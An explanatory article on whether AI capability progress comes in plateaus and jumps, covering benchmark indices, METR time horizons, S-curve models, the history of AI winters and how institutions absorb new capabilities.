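# Plateaus in AI progress and how societies can adapt to capability gains between them

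## What do a plateau in AI progress and the absorption of a capability mean?

A plateau in artificial intelligence (AI) is a period in which the most capable AI systems improve much more slowly than before. Frontier capability is what those systems can do at a given date. A jump is the opposite of a plateau, with frontier capability rising well above its earlier trend within a short time. Absorption means the changes in a society's work, organisation, rules and skills that let people use a capability and limit its harms. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic program has absorbed it only once staff know when to overrule it, liability for its mistakes has been settled, and the ward has rearranged its day around the faster results. The adoption lag is the time between a capability becoming available and its wide, productive use.

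Two claims about plateaus and absorption are often made together. The first is that AI progress comes in stages, with slow periods between fast gains. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, thinks this is possible for economic or technical reasons. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) gives a statistical version of this claim: recent gains fit an S-curve, where growth starts slowly, speeds up and levels off as a method nears its limit. However, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that progress has so far overtaken every predicted plateau. The second claim, which does not follow from the first, is that the slow periods give institutions time to catch up.

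### Four things people call a plateau

People use the word "plateau" for at least four different events. In the strict sense, a plateau is a stall in frontier capability. In a product stall, users stop noticing any improvement in the products they have. In an investment stall, investors stop increasing the money they put into AI. In an adoption stall, the number of people and firms using AI, or how deeply they use it, stops growing.

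These four events can cause one another, which is one reason people confuse them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a slow-progress scenario for 2030 in which an investment stall contributes to the slowdown. Investors see lower returns, developers can no longer expand their systems at the old rate, and capability still rises, but more slowly. Each of the four events can also happen alone.

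OpenAI's release of its model GPT-5 in August 2025 is a good case. Many users found it disappointing. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI will change society slowly, saw a surge of interest in their work afterwards, and in their guide to AI as Normal Technology they called this strange, since one product update says little about where AI is heading. The measurements bear them out. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, GPT-5 scored 150.00. The straight line that Epoch AI fits through successive record-holding models stands at 150.07 on the day of the release. Frontier capability was almost exactly on trend. (Epoch AI fitted that line in 2026, with models released after GPT-5 to guide it, so an observer in August 2025 had less to go on.)

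Investment had not stalled either. Early in 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), still described capital investment in AI infrastructure as unprecedented.

The record-holding models in the year before GPT-5 were "thinking" or reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, almost a year after OpenAI first added such models to its chatbot ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users turned to them on any given day. Use rose dramatically with GPT-5, which chose automatically between quick and slow answers. For most of a year, then, capabilities improved while few people used the best models, and use increased just as many people concluded that progress had stopped.

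### How researchers measure frontier capability

Capability has no natural unit, so researchers begin with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as exam questions, programming problems and puzzles, that are scored by a set rule. A benchmark is saturated once the best models come close to its highest possible score. Scores then flatten even if the models keep improving, so someone who follows only one benchmark could mistake its saturation for a plateau in AI progress. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

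The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a way round this. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one score, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that resembles item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, for how sharply scores climb as models get better. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

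1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should get half marks. Because different models take overlapping sets of benchmarks, the values of C, D and a can all come out of one calculation, and a model from 2023 ends up on the same scale as one from 2026 even if no single test could tell both of them apart from their rivals.

Epoch AI chose the scale arbitrarily, setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. This convention fixes GPT-5's score, but not how close it is to the trend line. A ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, if the statistical model is right. Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers can tune their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which would make some of them look more capable than they are.

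*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Their organisation, METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, pays skilled professionals to do self-contained jobs in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. An AI system then makes six attempts at each job. METR fits a curve to the results, showing how the chance of success falls as the human working time gets longer. The time horizon is the working time at which the curve crosses 50%.

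For GPT-5 that length was about 2 hours 17 minutes. This measures how long the tasks take a human expert, not how long GPT-5 can work unattended. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. Success also varies between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Unlike most paid work, the tasks come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of a particular firm, so the human baseline is closer to a new hire than to a colleague who has been there ten years.

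Such a measure can't pick out a plateau very precisely over a short period. One of its designers, writing for METR (2026), gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimated horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Small differences between neighbouring models therefore mean little, though a trend across several orders of magnitude can still be clear. Horizons also differ by type of work, and they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to look at a screen and operate a computer than for software tasks. Since May 2026 METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so a flat stretch above that level could simply mean that METR had run out of long tasks.

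The time horizon and the ECI share a weakness because both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, and developers can train models directly on such tasks. If the two rise or flatten together, their agreement is weaker confirmation of the trend than agreement between two independent measures would be.

### From invention to social effect

A model can top every benchmark without changing anything outside the laboratory. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates invention from the innovation and diffusion that follow it. Invention is the development of new AI methods, innovation is the making of products that consumers and businesses can use, and diffusion is the spread of those products through the economy. The essay divides diffusion into the learning that individual users must do and the adaptation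 of organisations, laws and norms. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives an example and a type of evidence for each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop methods that give models new abilities | Large language models, the technology behind chatbots | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | Firms turn those abilities into products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test how much a tool helps the people who use it |
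| Diffusion: early adoption | People take up the products and learn what they are good for | Individuals who build simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Diffusion: adaptation | Organisations, laws and norms change | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators |

Most confusion starts when people mistake progress in one row for progress in the next. A model passing the bar exam is a result about invention, but as Narayanan points out, lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. A chatbot company can release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but this is deployment of a product, and it doesn't show how many of them use the ability, for how long or for what. For the last stage, Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. They hold that each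 stage has its own speed limit. Most of absorption happens in the bottom two rows.

Sarma and colleagues use a coarser division into three stages. A capability exists from the first time any system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment comes when the capability is part of widely used products or workflows but broad social effects have not yet appeared. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. The division is meant to explain why forecasters who seem to disagree may be predicting different events. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because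 the economist is predicting societal transformation, which can come years after the capability first exists.

The two accounts differ on when AI begins to have consequences, which affects what absorption has to include. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so society has many places to intervene along the way. Sarma and colleagues warn that a dangerous capability can have consequences before it is widely used, including in cybersecurity and biological research. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since somebody must still use a model to do harm with it. But a few attackers can do so without the retraining programmes and new business models that wide adoption requires. Society may therefore have to finish the part of absorption that limits harm long before the part that yields benefits. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues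 would tie safety measures to capability itself while letting labour and education policy follow the economic evidence.

### Two kinds of overhang

Writers on AI use the word "overhang" for two largely unrelated gaps. One, the capability overhang, is the gap between what existing AI systems can do and what people and organisations use them for. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares the tools' abilities with how people typically use them, while OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) compares those abilities with the value that people, businesses and countries capture. These comparisons can give different results, because a firm can use AI a great deal and gain little from it.

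To measure the gap, OpenAI counts how much computation its models use on reasoning for each user. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much as the median user, which shows that people use the same tool in very different ways. But the figure is a poor measure of the overhang itself because, as OpenAI admits, it compares users with one another and not with the limits of the technology. More computation also need not mean more useful work, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in getting people to use its product more.

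A resource overhang consists of computing power, energy and talent that build up during a plateau and speed progress once it ends. The idea comes from Leicht, who observes that chips can keep getting cheaper while AI research is stuck, because many other industries want them too. In Leicht's example, if the language models of 2024 had first appeared when computing was a hundred times more cost-efficient, developers could have scaled them up much faster, and legislators would have had much less time to react.

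The present AI boom also drew on stored-up resources, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and those chips suited language models well. Vast amounts of text were already digital, and most office work had long been done on computers. AI firms could use all of this at once, which sped the technology along. However, these resources had built up for reasons unrelated to AI, and not during a plateau in it.

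During a plateau, each firm that learns to use existing models narrows the capability overhang, because the frontier is barely moving. The resource overhang may widen over the same period.

### Why a plateau need not buy time

If AI progress comes in stages, a plateau guarantees only that frontier capability rises more slowly. Whether institutions catch up depends first on how long the plateau lasts compared with the adoption lag. A two-year plateau does little for an industry that needs ten years to reorganise. Existing models also continue to have new effects during a plateau. If there is a large capability overhang when it begins, schools, courts and employers will face new uses of AI every month even though no model has become more capable.

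The cause of the plateau also matters. A technical obstacle might leave plenty of money for the slow work of fitting AI into firms and public services, whereas an investment stall could cut that money along with the research budget. The effects also depend on what people choose to do during the plateau. Leicht expects political interest in regulation to fade while resources for the next jump accumulate.

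Waiting for a plateau before acting is a separate risk. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* argues that an institution that waits for a plateau that never comes will face larger changes with less time, while one that prepares loses nothing if a plateau does come. That overstates the case for preparing, because retraining staff for tools that never arrive wastes money and damages credibility. But much of the preparation is for models that already exist, so it stays useful whether or not capabilities jump again.

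## Why might AI progress come in stages?

Progress with a single AI method tends to follow an S-curve. It is slow at first, while researchers learn how to make the method work. They can then improve the results quickly by adding data and computing power, until each further gain takes more of both than the last. If the next method takes over only after the old one has levelled off, overall progress comes in stages.

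Language models have already gone through one change of this kind. Developers first improved them mostly by pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of documents. Since OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, developers have relied more and more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers.

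Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, traced an S-curve within reinforcement learning itself. They spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time, mostly on a fairly small model that was learning to solve mathematics problems, and found that the share of problems it solved, R, follows

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent so far, R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling on the score, M is the compute needed for half the gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run closely predicted the second half. The ceiling also depended on details of the method. For example, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61.

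Scores on a set of problems were bound to level off, since no model can solve more than 100% of them. But this limit is hard to detect before scores get close to it. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), scores usually flatten only at more compute than most training runs can use. Up to that point, a formula with no upper limit, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score, fits about as well as one with a limit.

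### How limited methods can add up to steady growth

A limit on each method does not by itself produce a plateau. Suppose the logarithm of frontier capability is a sum of S-curves, one for each method, each given by 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the time since that curve's midpoint. Because the curves add up to the logarithm of capability, each method multiplies capability by a fixed factor over its lifetime. Each curve completes the middle three-quarters of its rise in about four time units and climbs fastest at its midpoint.

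If a long series of successors arrives with midpoints 4 units apart, then halfway between two midpoints the older method has slowed to 42% of its top speed and the newer one has reached 42% of its own. With the small contributions of the other curves, growth at this slowest moment is still about 75% of its peak. With noisy measurements, most observers would take this for a steady exponential trend. If the midpoints are 10 units apart, both methods are moving at less than 3% of their top speed halfway between them, and growth falls to about 5% of its peak.

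| Time between successors | Slowest growth as a share of peak growth | The same interval in years, if a method's main rise takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 75% | 2 |
| 6 units | 36% | 3 |
| 8 units | 14% | 4 |
| 10 units | 5% | 5 |

A plateau therefore requires both a limit on each method and a delay before the next one arrives. The delay doesn't have to be very long. In the two-year example, if methods arrive five years apart, growth stays below a quarter of its peak for more than two years at a time.

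The arithmetic also assumes that progress comes from a few large methods. If it came from thousands of small improvements arriving at random, their curves would add up to a smooth one, and no single delay would matter much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers some evidence that progress is concentrated. It estimates that, at the scale of 2023 training runs, switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use, cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. All the improvements it counted cut compute by a combined factor of about 3,360, so the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. However, these figures are extrapolated from much smaller experiments, and an earlier estimate put the total gain at a factor of 22,000, so the study may have missed some improvements.

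### Two S-curves fitted to the time horizon

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani apply this idea to METR's time horizon, h, which they split into a base part and a reasoning part:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Both b and r are S-curves in the model's release date, and r applies only to models that developers have trained to reason. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. The parts multiply because reasoning training helps a stronger base model more. On this account, base models improved exponentially until about 2023, then slowed because scaling them further cost too much. Reasoning training arrived soon enough that the total still appeared to grow exponentially.

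Their theorem concerns a simpler version, a product of k S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints at α, 2α and so on up to kα, where α is at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Up to time 0, f grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(kx) to within a factor of five. From time 0 to the last midpoint, it roughly follows exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²), so its percentage growth rate falls. After the last midpoint, f lies between 1/4 and 1, and growth is almost over. Progress from overlapping technologies can therefore look exponential for a long time and still plateau once the last of them matures.

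Ge, Bastani and Bastani make capability itself S-shaped, whereas the sum of S-curves above made its logarithm S-shaped. The logarithm of an S-curve has no slow start. It climbs in a nearly straight line and then flattens, so in the theorem all k technologies grow at full speed from the beginning and stop growing one by one. That produces a long slowdown and a single final plateau, never a plateau followed by a jump. The fitted formula can produce a jump because of the 1 in its bracket. While r is close to zero, reasoning leaves the horizon unchanged. As r rises, reasoning multiplies the horizon by up to 1 + γ₂, after which it adds no further growth.

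An S-curve's inflection point is the date at which it stops speeding up and begins to slow. The estimated inflection point is 21 November 2024 for the base curve and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning curve. A single S-curve fitted to all the horizons has its inflection point on 6 June 2025. The two-part model and METR's exponential trend make similar predictions until about July 2026 and then diverge, so later measurements can show which is more accurate.

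These dates are based on 15 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and the error was measured on the same models used to fit the curves. The single S-curve has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the S-curve, which was fitted to minimise that error, whereas METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons.

Whether a curve is fitted to raw horizons or to their logarithms matters a lot when the data run from seconds to hours. A curve might miss a two-hour horizon by 10%, or 12 minutes, and a six-second horizon by a factor of ten, which is less than a minute. In a least-squares fit to raw horizons, the first miss counts nearly 180 times as much as the second, but in a fit to logarithms, the second counts nearly 600 times as much as the first. The single S-curve was fitted to raw horizons, so it mostly describes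 the last few models and can be badly wrong about the early ones.

Another of the paper's results shows how little can be concluded from the error scores. The paper also tests a version of the two-part model with exponential curves in place of S-curves. By shrinking the contribution of reasoning, that version can match METR's exponential almost exactly, yet its error was 2,875, more than eight times METR's, so the shape of the curve can't explain the difference. The paper fits the two-part models to the probability of success on each task, which is a third criterion, and acknowledges that the comparison is not fair.

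The single S-curve also implies a ceiling. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its inflection, and this one's inflection came before GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The curve's ceiling is therefore about four and a half hours at most. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was already above that, at 4 hours 49 minutes, though with a very wide margin. The two-part model is harder to refute in this way, but it has no term for a third technology, so a plateau after reasoning is built into it. The paper leaves it to people who know the field to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming.

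### What can delay a successor

Compute is the easiest constraint to model, because developers need it both for large training runs and for the experiments that lead to better methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and that this efficiency improves as researchers spend more compute on experiments. They add two observations, that horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. It follows that

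growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

for some constant c. If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon. When they put in OpenAI's own spending projections, which slow down from about 2028, a model with a one-month horizon arrived in 2033 instead of 2029.

The result depends on the assumption that compute, rather than the number or skill of researchers, limits progress in algorithms. This excludes the possibility that AI systems do the research and speed it up without more chips. As a check, the authors compared models of different sizes from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models trained with more compute had longer horizons, roughly as expected, though the gains levelled off somewhat at the top. If the authors are right, slower growth in compute would slow AI progress proportionally, and would cause a plateau only if compute almost stopped growing.

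Power and money affect AI progress mainly by determining how much compute is available. A data centre that cannot get a grid connection cannot train models, and investors who expect lower returns pay for fewer chips. Data is a separate limit, because pre-training relies on a finite supply of text that people have already written. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this limit by letting models learn from their own attempts, but somebody has to build the practice problems and ways to mark the answers. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) says much of what AI companies buy for this purpose is poor quality, though he thinks this is fixable.

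The remaining possibility is that nobody has had the right idea, a problem that money does less to solve. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made this case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever argued that companies like scaling because it is a low-risk investment, since they know that more data and compute will give them something. As a result, he said, everyone did the same thing, and there are now more companies than ideas. If he is right, the success of one method can delay the discovery of the next.

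Sutskever doubts that a shortage of chips would prevent the discovery. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, needed two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. So a compute shortage may make it much harder for other people to find out that a new idea works, even if it does little to stop someone from having the idea.

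### Is a new idea missing?

Sutskever divides recent AI progress into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He thinks the field is now back to research, "just with big computers", because current methods will "go some distance and then peter out". In his view, they lack reliable generalisation. Models need far more examples than people do, and what they learn carries over less well to new situations. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins, but who will have a worse career than a classmate who did nearly as well after 100 hours.

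The computer scientist Yann LeCun also expects a dead end, for a different reason. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience in April that language models are helpless in the physical world because they can't predict the effects of their actions. He wants to build "world models", which predict the next state of the world from its present state and a proposed action, so that a system can plan. At best, he said, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence.

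LeCun often points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. Sutskever finds this example weaker than it looks, because evolution may have already given people excellent vision and movement. He is more impressed that people learn mathematics and programming so efficiently, because evolution had no time to prepare them for either. But LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that language models do well in those two subjects, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 in *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026). The two agree that something is missing but disagree about what, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either diagnosis. Both also run companies that have raised a billion dollars or more to pursue an alternative.

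Lambert has a more moderate view. He expects models to become superhuman at engineering AI systems within a few years, which will make experiments much easier and AI much cheaper to run, but he does not think this will make models "dramatically different in nature". He argues that good ideas become more valuable as engineering gets easier.

None of the three predicts a plateau in the strict sense. Lambert expects rapid progress. Sutskever says that systems will keep improving and may earn enormous revenues even if the approach stalls, and he puts a system that learns as well as a person 5 to 20 years away. A method can fall short of human-like learning and still produce systems far more capable than today's. Lambert's forecast also affects the S-curve arithmetic, because if AI makes experiments easier to run, researchers can try more ideas in a year, and the next method may arrive before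 the present one has slowed much.

### How a delay could make the next jump larger

If a resource overhang builds up while researchers search for a new method, developers can scale that method up faster once they have it. If they scale it up in half the usual time, the peak growth rate of its S-curve doubles, even if the method itself is no better.

An idea that arrives late may also have a larger total effect, because some ideas help more when compute is plentiful. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, grew with the size of the training run. In very small runs, all the improvements that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested produced a combined gain of only about 8 times, compared with the thousands of times it estimated for 2023.

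The size of the overhang depends on the cause of the delay. Chips and power can accumulate while progress waits for a new idea or more data. They can't if compute, power or money is short, although untested ideas might. Sutskever describes the 1990s as such a period, when people had good ideas but their computers were too small to demonstrate them convincingly. An investment stall would probably leave the smallest overhang of AI chips.

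Even existing chips are not always available. Sutskever notes that AI companies devote much of their compute to serving customers. If demand stays high during a plateau, a developer who wants to scale up a new method has to take chips away from paying users or wait for more.

The transformer is a mixed precedent. It appeared in 2017, when graphics chips were already plentiful, but took about five years to lead to a chatbot with a mass audience. Researchers had to learn how to scale it, and investors had to be convinced. Neither should take as long next time, since the data centres and investors are already there. Sutskever adds that once one company shows that something different is possible, the others will start looking for it. No one has yet measured how much faster a successor would spread with these resources already in place, so the resource overhang is a plausible mechanism but not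 an established one.

### How often do technologies jump?

If a missing idea could cause a sudden leap in AI, one would expect to find such leaps in the history of other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for them. Its researchers collected cases that seemed likely to contain a leap, such as the cotton gin and the atomic bomb, and chose measures of progress for each. They then calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend each advance came. For example, suppose a technology had reached 600 units and was gaining two a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for a meaningful comparison.

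AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* examined 38 trends and found only ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. About a third of the trends (32%) contained such a leap, and the average rate was one per thousand years of a given trend. Since the researchers picked trends that looked likely to jump, the rate for technology in general should be lower. Many of the historical figures are rough, but the researchers would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three events.

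Some of the leaps were huge. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable represented about 2,000 years of progress in the speed of messages. Neither of the two AI cases, chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and AlexNet, showed a leap of even ten years, though AlexNet could be compared with only two years of earlier competition results.

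AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers the argument that intelligence might depend on one simple insight, whose discovery would cause a sudden leap in progress. It replies that people have invented many simple things, yet such leaps have been rare. It also doubts that hardware alone could cause a leap. If extra computers gave outsized returns, developers would already be using them, so the opportunity would have to appear suddenly. A late idea that arrives during a resource overhang creates such an opportunity. AI Impacts finds the existing arguments for a leap weak but considers the question open.

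AI Impacts' evidence counts against a leap equal to a century, or even a decade, of progress. It is much less informative about the jumps that matter here, because AI has been improving so fast. Kwa, West and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Ten years of progress at that rate would multiply it by about 145,000. A single release that brought two years of progress would multiply it by about eleven, which would be a very large jump for an employer or a regulator but would not appear in AI Impacts' count.

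A smooth trend can also have sudden effects. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI to a nuclear reaction. The reaction dies out if each neutron releases slightly less than one more on average, but adding a little uranium can raise that number above one, and the reaction then runs away. The site argues that human brains crossed a similar threshold, since they are built much like chimpanzee brains but are three or four times larger, and that AI may cross one when it gains a last missing piece, perhaps long-term memory. This is an argument from analogy, and by the site's own account nobody knows where the thresholds are. But the argument is compatible with steady progress. For example, if an AI agent can do nine of the ten steps of a cyberattack, the attacker still needs an expert for the tenth until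 a modest improvement in the agent removes that need.

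## Has AI progress stalled before, and is it stalling now?

AI research has been through two long slumps, known as AI winters, which began in the 1970s and the late 1980s. Funding and confidence disappeared quickly in both. It is harder to establish how far technical progress slowed, because nobody was running a common set of tests on each new system.

### The AI winters

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council. He concluded that its methods worked on toy problems but failed on realistic ones, where the number of possibilities to search grows explosively. British funders then withdrew support from all but a few universities. The US military research agency DARPA also became stricter about funding. It had paid for a five-year speech recognition programme, and in 1976 one of the resulting systems, Harpy, met the programme's goal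 of recognising connected speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. DARPA still declined to fund a successor programme.

The second winter followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply many if-then rules collected from specialists. They were expensive to keep up to date, and they failed on cases the rules did not cover. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, the specialised computers that many expert systems ran on, collapsed as ordinary workstations became good enough to replace them. DARPA cut its AI spending at about the same time.

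Other methods kept improving. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, the procedure that neural networks still use to learn from their errors. Three years later Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used it to train a network that read handwritten postcodes. Chess programs also got stronger, and one beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988.

The winters were therefore stalls in investment, though particular methods had also reached their limits. The winters are weak evidence that the field as a whole had plateaued. Funders react to the gap between results and promises, and the Harpy case suggests that they may withdraw even when researchers deliver what they promised.

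### The "wall" of late 2024

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that larger training runs were producing smaller gains than they once had. The Information wrote that OpenAI employees who had tested Orion, the company's next large model, found that it improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued, and Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Most of this evidence came from employees speaking privately to reporters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on social media that there was no wall.

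The narrow claim about pre-training holds up fairly well. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. On Epoch AI's ECI, GPT-4.5 scores about 11 points above GPT-4, whereas GPT-4 scores about 21 points above InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained by OpenAI to follow instructions. The index can place models as old as InstructGPT only roughly. GPT-4.5 also scored five points below o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier.

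The broader claim that AI progress as a whole was stalling proved wrong within a year. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score rose from 136.6 on the day of The Information's report to 150.3 twelve months later. That gain of almost 14 points compares with about 10 in the twelve months before the report. The reporters were describing a method that had begun to level off, but the first of its successors, reasoning models, had come out two months earlier. Reasoning models set every new record in the year after the report.

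### The reception of GPT-5

Claims that AI progress had hit a wall returned in August 2025, after the release of GPT-5. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the model overhyped and underwhelming, and pointed to mistakes that users had quickly found. In The New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked what would happen if AI did not get much better. He argued that pre-training had stopped producing large gains and that the techniques companies now used instead were producing modest ones.

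GPT-5 was on trend, but some people had expected a jump. Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* of having seen reasonably good arguments that models might reach a time horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5 reached little more than two. Even so, Greenblatt calculated that horizons were doubling somewhat faster than before, about every 135 days in 2025 compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run.

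Over the next twelve months, the highest ECI score rose by another 12.5 points, reaching 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Time horizons grew even faster. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra, who now works at METR, expected it to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By early March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

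### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Two predictions of a stall failed, but that doesn't settle whether progress was steady or speeding up. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI compared eight possible curves on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to a certain date, predicted the scores of later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. This test is harder than the one Ge, Bastani and Bastani gave their S-curves, which did not involve predicting the scores of unseen models. Epoch AI ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff date, a period it had chosen in advance.

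The simplest candidate was a single straight line. Two others allowed the pace to change once, one with separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models and the other with a break in a single line. The remaining five could only bend upwards, ranging from a slight logarithmic curve to a hyperbola that goes to infinity on a particular date.

| Measure | What it covers | Did progress speed up? |
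|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks combined | Yes |
| METR time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Mostly software tasks | Yes |
| Combined mathematics index | Problems from several mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Machine-learning problems, with five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools | No, a single straight line fitted best |

Across the three measures on which progress sped up, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off rise and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well, so the results fit either a single change of pace or an acceleration that is still under way.

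It is also a limited test for a plateau, because none of the eight curves can level off gradually as an S-curve does. The separate lines could have shown slower progress among reasoning models, but they showed faster progress. Even so, a slowdown that began only a few months before April 2026 would have been easy to miss.

Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML V2 differs because developers have not been training models for such constrained conditions. The result may also come from a lack of data, since the index covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

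Later figures from Epoch AI support the two-line description. The best ECI score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The cause of the change is less clear, because developers began to train more with reinforcement learning and to let models use more computing power on each answer at about the same time. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the break in the ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, though the break in METR's horizons came in October. Neither date is precise, because so few models set records.

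### How the scale affects the answer

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that people cannot properly judge whether AI is "hitting the wall" without a scale on which every unit represents the same improvement, just as every degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. No such scale exists for AI. The ECI has risen linearly since 2024 while the time horizon has grown exponentially, although both describe largely the same models.

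*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises at a constant rate with the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder, but difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

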